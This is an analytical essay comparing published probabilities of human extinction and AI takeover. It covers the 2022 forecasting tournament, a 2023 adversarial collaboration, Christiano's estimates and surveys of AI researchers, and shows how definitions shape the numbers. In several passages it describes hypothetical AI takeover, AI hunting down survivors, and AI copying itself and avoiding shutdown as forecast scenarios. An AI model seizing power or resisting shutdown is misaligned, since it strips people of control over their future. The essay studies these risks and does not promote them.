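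- *Will human-derived minds have been able to overrule AI systems for the previous ten years?* The answer is yes if, in the places where most of these minds live, they have successfully reversed AI decisions about armed force, electricity and food during that time. It is also yes if AI systems made no such decisions. It is no if there are no human-derived minds left.

The genetic limit in the first question has to be loose enough to cover everyone alive in 2026, including people with an extra chromosome. A geneticist would need to set it, and it might also cover a revived Neanderthal. The second question doesn't require consciousness, because no judge could be sure of detecting it. The rules should also address minds that uploads create by combining parts of themselves, which are the closest thing uploads have to children. Including them would be simplest.

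The third question is the hardest to judge. "Permanent" loss of power is impossible to verify in 2100, so the draft uses ten years instead. An AI system could also let people win small disputes while keeping control of everything important, so the judges should look for reversals that left the system worse off. Redwood's definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems acquired through trades with people, provided the systems largely honoured those trades. If the people of future C handed over control in such trades, Redwood would not call it a takeover, but the answer to the third question would still be no.

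One panel could judge all three, giving a preliminary verdict every ten years so that later members can see how earlier ones interpreted the rules. In future C, AI systems might choose the panel, so its members should publish their evidence as well as their conclusion.

Here are the answers for the four test futures. Future D takes a million years, so its row assumes that someone asks the same questions at that later date.

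| Future | Biological humans? | Human-derived minds? | Able to overrule AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 survivors | yes | yes | yes, if no AI system rules them |
| B: everyone an upload | no | yes | yes, if the uploads govern themselves |
| C: comfortable, but AI decides everything | yes | yes | no |
| D: descendants become a new species | no, if they exceed the genetic limit | yes, if they still reason and use language | depends on the AI systems of the time |

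The first three questions have the same answers for Future A as for a world of ten billion people who govern themselves. Distinguishing the two requires a fourth question about collapse, with minimum levels for things like food and manufacturing.

Readers can also use the three answers to work out what a forecaster expects. The forecaster in the opening example would answer 80% to the first question, 95% to the second and, if the uploads govern themselves, 65% to the third. A reader who knew that the forecaster was considering only the four futures in that example could calculate the probability of each. The chance that everyone dies is 5% (100 − 95), the chance that everyone uploads is 15% (95 − 80), and the chance that AI runs everything is 30% (95 − 65), which leaves 50% for biological people who run their own affairs. If the forecaster also thought that AI systems might rule over the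 uploads, the three answers would no longer be enough to calculate these probabilities, and the forecaster would have to publish a probability for each combination of answers.

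## Comparing estimates that rest on different definitions

Few forecasters publish enough answers for readers to work out what they expect. Usually they give a single percentage, and someone else compares it with a percentage for a different event. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, for example, says that Ord put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 16%, sixteen times the 1% from a group of superforecasters. But Ord's estimate, about one in six, was for existential catastrophe by 2120. Existential catastrophe includes futures where people survive but their potential is destroyed. Ord may well have thought extinction more likely than the superforecasters did, but the two figures don't show how much more likely.

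### Five things to record

Before comparing two estimates, a reader should write down for each one:

- the surviving entity, such as biological humans
- the bad outcomes that count, with any numerical threshold
- the causes that count, such as AI alone or anything at all
- the date
- who answered, when, and what they had to assume

If the first four match, the remaining difference comes from who the respondents were and how they were questioned. If the outcomes don't match, one often contains the other, and the probability of the broader outcome is then an upper limit on that of the narrower one. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, to which Ord gives a one in six chance by 2120, so his probability of extinction by then can't be higher than that. It could be 15% or 1%. Anyone who wants a figure for extinction has to guess what share of those catastrophes would leave nobody alive,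 and should label it as a guess.

Hadshar, writing for the Forecasting Research Institute, handles differing definitions with footnotes. One row of her comparison gives the superforecasters' 2.13% chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Beside it is Carlsmith's figure of about 14% by 2070. She explains in the footnote that Carlsmith's figure is for AI systems seeking power in ways that do, say, a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen without anyone dying. The figure is the product of four probabilities (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%). A reader who skipped the footnote would think Carlsmith gave the same event more than six times the probability.

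The table below lists the main estimates. Several come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 follow-up with people who strongly disagreed about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of AI researchers. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published his personal estimates in *My views on "doom"* (2023). The newest figures are from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Estimates marked as history date from 2023 or earlier, before several years of fast AI progress, and the people who made them may have changed their minds.

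| Respondents | Surviving entity | Outcome counted | Cause | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 (history) | humanity, including new moral agents | loss of long-term potential | any | 2120 | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament, 2022 (history) | humans | fewer than 5,000 left | any | 2100 | superforecasters 1%, experts 6% |
| Tournament, 2022 (history) | humans | fewer than 5,000 left | AI | 2100 | superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
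| Tournament, 2022 (history) | humans | over 10% die within five years | AI | 2100 | superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| Follow-up study, 2023 (history) | humans and their economy | extinction or unrecoverable collapse | AI | 2100 | sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (history) | the human species and its power | extinction or similar disempowerment | AI | varies | 5% or 10% |
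| Christiano, 2023 (history) | human control | takeover by AI | AI | none given | 22% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | biological humans | none left | any | 2100 | 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | humans | over 10% die within five years | AI | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The Metaculus forecasters and the superforecasters both gave a 1% chance, but to different events. Future A, with its 3,000 survivors, would count as extinction in the tournament but as survival on Metaculus. The two groups might therefore disagree about the future even though their estimates match.

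The 2026 panel used the same 10% threshold and date as the tournament, but comparing the two gives only a weak reason to think that experts have become less worried since they said 12%. If intermediate speeds of progress bring intermediate risk, one person with consistent beliefs would have to put the overall probability between the figures for slow and rapid progress, and therefore below 12%. However, the two studies asked different experts, and the 12% is the median of only 30 people.

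Estimates in the 2026 survey also vary greatly with the threshold used. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an event that kills over a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median estimate was 1% assuming slow progress and 5% assuming rapid progress. A writer could truthfully give any of these figures as the chance of an "AI disaster".

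### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then compared reasons in teams and revised their answers. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other participants' answers. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

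Participants who scored best on this measure gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

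In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the organisers split existential catastrophe into questions about extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, and questions about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's people within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. The superforecasters' figure is nine times their figure for extinction, and the experts' is just over three times theirs.

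The number of deaths chosen as the threshold changes which danger looks worse. Superforecasters thought a catastrophe from nuclear weapons by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one from AI (4% against 2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons (0.38% against 0.074%). Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

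The tournament also asked for the year of human extinction. Williams, who co-wrote the institute's account of these answers, reports these medians:

| Group | Year of extinction | People still to be born |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 15,000 | 500 billion |
| Experts | 6261 | 135 billion |
| College graduates in a public survey | 2500 | 9 billion |

A footnote defines "human" for these questions by adapting the Metaculus wording about live births and shared offspring. It adds a third way to qualify, which is that at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify the creature as *Homo*. An infertile person from an artificial womb, whom the Metaculus wording arguably left out, would presumably qualify. As on Metaculus, uploads never count. The year 15,000 is therefore a guess at when biological people will be gone, and a forecaster who expected everyone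 to upload happily in 2090 should have answered 2090.

The experts' and superforecasters' dates are later than their risk estimates for this century might suggest. A constant hazard rate that gives a 1% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 would give humanity an even chance of lasting until about 7400. At the rate that gives 6%, the date would be about 2900. Both groups gave dates thousands of years later than these, though the comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions that may not have used identical definitions. The later dates make sense if both groups expected the danger to fall after this century. Participants disagreed about this "time of perils" idea, and about whether posthuman beings would emerge.

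The graduates' two answers are hard to reconcile. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, nine billion people will be born within 70 years, so either births will nearly stop or humanity will end long before 2500. The graduates probably answered the questions without checking one against the other.

The two main groups discussed their disagreements for four months, and few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others would be. Recruitment may also have contributed to the gap, since the experts' 6% estimate comes from a particular set of experts. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes the finding that about 42% of the experts, but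 only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common topic.

### Two groups chosen for disagreeing

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the groups would have moved closer if they had spent more time on AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Because the organisers selected people for their disagreement, neither group's median represents informed opinion in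 general.

This study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million.

If the 3,000 survivors of future A eventually grew to more than a million and their economy recovered, the disaster would count as extinction in the tournament but not as an existential catastrophe in the follow-up study. Neither study would count future C, where people are comfortable and AI decides everything, as a disaster.

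The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online, and met opponents on video calls where each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that fall was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI that spring.

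The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. Among the best was a finding by METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement isn't about the next few years. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

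### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Some of the disagreement might have been about the last survivors. Sceptics often argued that killing everyone is very hard, so they could have expected AI to kill billions and still given extinction a tiny probability. The study therefore included questions about less complete disasters:

| Question about AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
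|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of a broader set of harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

The broader set includes extinction, a fall of more than half in the population, and very low well-being. Well-being counts as very low if people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country, Bolivia, was at about 5.7 when the study took place.)

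Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where the groups nearly agree. But the question in that row covers more kinds of harm and a much longer period than the question in the top row, so comparing the two doesn't show which change brought the groups together. The third row helps separate the effects of the two changes, because it uses the broader set of harms but keeps the date at 2100.

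How much of the gap comes from the definition depends on how one measures disagreement. If it is measured as a ratio, the definition accounts for most of the gap, since broadening the harms reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6 and extending the period then reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, broadening the harms widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it. Percentage points matter more to someone deciding how much harm to expect this century, and ratios can exaggerate disagreement when probabilities are very small. On either measure, the groups still disagreed substantially about this century when they considered the same harms.

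Even the third row doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the definition. It comes from a survey that a participant suggested during the project, and respondents had to assume that nothing other than AI had caused extinction. Each group also had only eleven people, so one or two unusual answers could move a median. The sceptics' medians for the three parts of the thousand years (7.6%, 12% and 20%) add up to about 40%, but their median chance of avoiding all the harms was 70%, which implies only a 30% chance of at least one of them. Medians from separate questions are often inconsistent like this.

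The survey also shows that the concerned group was more pessimistic than the sceptics about extinction but more optimistic about AI making life excellent. The median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% for the concerned group and about 0.02% for the sceptics. The sceptics gave higher probabilities to futures where people live on in misery, such as a surveillance state that someone runs with AI (4%, against the concerned group's 2%). The concerned group gave a 38% chance to a future with powerful AI, no extinction and well-being above 8 out of 10, while the sceptics gave it 13.5%.

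Some individual participants changed their numbers because they had thought again about the definition:

- One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% partly because of futures in which AI takes over and people don't die out. Those futures don't count under the study's rules, and the participant tentatively gave them a 10% chance.
- One sceptic raised an estimate after noticing that a collapse before 2100 could count even if extinction followed a century or two later. The sceptic then lowered it after working out that output below $1 trillion would probably mean that at least 85% of people had died.

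The rule about causes could matter as much. For the question about 60% of people dying, the event counted if it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. A sceptic with the pseudonym Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that almost any disaster short of an asteroid would meet this test. Under such a loose rule, a nuclear war that AI helped to start counts as an AI catastrophe, so someone who compared the result with a separate estimate for nuclear war might count the same deaths twice.

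A clause about control had a similar effect on a question about economic growth. Participants were asked how their estimate of existential catastrophe would change if world output grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070. One concerned participant thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and raised their estimate to 60%. Another lowered theirs to 1%, mainly because the rules excluded output from AI that humans did not control. On that reading, the growth could happen only if people had already learned to control very capable systems.

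### When AI becomes the main force

The study also asked when AI would have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and gained at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

Like the other group, the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They thought that some important tasks would still need humans, that AI would be slow to acquire physical abilities, and that people might choose not to deploy it widely.

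In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study, a reader objected that the displacement question lumps together very different futures. AI could seize power by force, but it could also become the main force in events in several other ways:

- People might follow the advice of AI systems that really do represent their interests.
- They might gradually enhance themselves until they had become artificial intelligences.
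- They might carefully choose AI successors that share their values and hand over their resources.

The objection is a good one, because Torres and Hanson could agree that all of this would happen by 2045, and Torres would still call much of it extinction under another name while Hanson would welcome our descendants. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some participants did not consider displacement necessarily bad. Some sceptics also expected humans and AI to merge gradually, in a way that wouldn't fit neatly into the study's categories.

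The answers are still informative if we read them as being about power and assume nothing about survival. The median concerned participant gave displacement by 2045 about a 50% chance, but existential catastrophe by 2100 only a 20% chance. Taken at face value, these medians imply at least a 30% chance that AI displaces humans this century without extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. That could mean future C or a handover that everyone wanted. The same reader thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and so thought the report's focus on extinction might be misleading.

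### Christiano's separate numbers

Christiano avoids some of the confusion between definitions by giving separate estimates for takeover, mass death and a ruined future. He measures the periods they cover from the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, rather than up to a calendar date.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
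| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 20% consists of 11% for deaths from an AI takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, the same 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. The 11% is half of the 22%, so Christiano expected most people to survive in about half of all takeovers.

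These numbers all come from one person, so differences in belief can't explain why the largest is more than twice the smallest. A journalist who asked for Christiano's "probability of doom" could have printed 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is a probability of extinction, since "most humans die" allows for billions of survivors. The 20% happens to match the median of the concerned group in the 2023 study, but that group was estimating a far more complete disaster. Christiano told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, so the difference between 20% and 22% means very little.

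### Surveys of AI researchers

The surveys by Grace and colleagues combine outcomes that Christiano keeps apart. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Those given an extinction question saw one of three versions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version concerned AI advances causing this outcome, another limited that question to the next hundred years, and the third concerned humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it.

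The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance was 47% for AI advances in general, 51% for inability to control AI, and 41% with the time limit. The time limit excludes later disasters, so the lower figure makes sense. But losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it shouldn't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. Mentioning a specific failure may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

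Every version of the question counts future C as a disaster if the loss of power is permanent. A researcher who answered 10% might have been thinking almost entirely of death or almost entirely of comfortable dependence, and we can't tell which from the answer. It is therefore a misreading to say that "AI researchers give a 5% chance of extinction", even though the question includes the word "extinction".

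For another question, researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%. "Extremely bad" sounds broader than extinction or disempowerment, but fewer researchers gave it a high probability. Having to spread 100% over five outcomes may have lowered the figure for the worst one.

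Wording also had large effects where the definition barely changed. Surveyed researchers forecast an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Some researchers gave the probability of a milestone by fixed years, while others gave the years by which it would reach fixed probabilities. For machines surpassing people at every task, the first group put the even chance 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away.

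College graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. According to Grace and colleagues, the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, and were much lower when the question gave example odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think researchers may be less susceptible because of their training, but the effect could still be large. When two surveys of the public disagree by a factor of ten, it isn't safe to assume that different definitions are the cause.

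Another limitation is that only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. They looked for signs that people with particular opinions were more likely to respond, and found no effect large enough to change the results much. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so few had a strong interest in AI risk.

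### Whether the forecasters were right so far

When two groups disagree about the same event, their past accuracy might show which to trust. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about AI's performance in tests and competitions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

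Experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in general, which helped their forecasts on AI and hurt them elsewhere.

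Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did better than the public but did not beat simple rules, such as assuming current trends would continue. More importantly for survival estimates, accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-term risk.

Superforecasters may have underestimated the risk of extinction because they underestimated AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world as profoundly. Among superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction in their tournament forecasts. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question didn't define extinction or limit it to AI, so part of the increase could come from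 the wording. Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would therefore raise their estimate about fourfold, but only to half of what the experts had said before making the same assumption.
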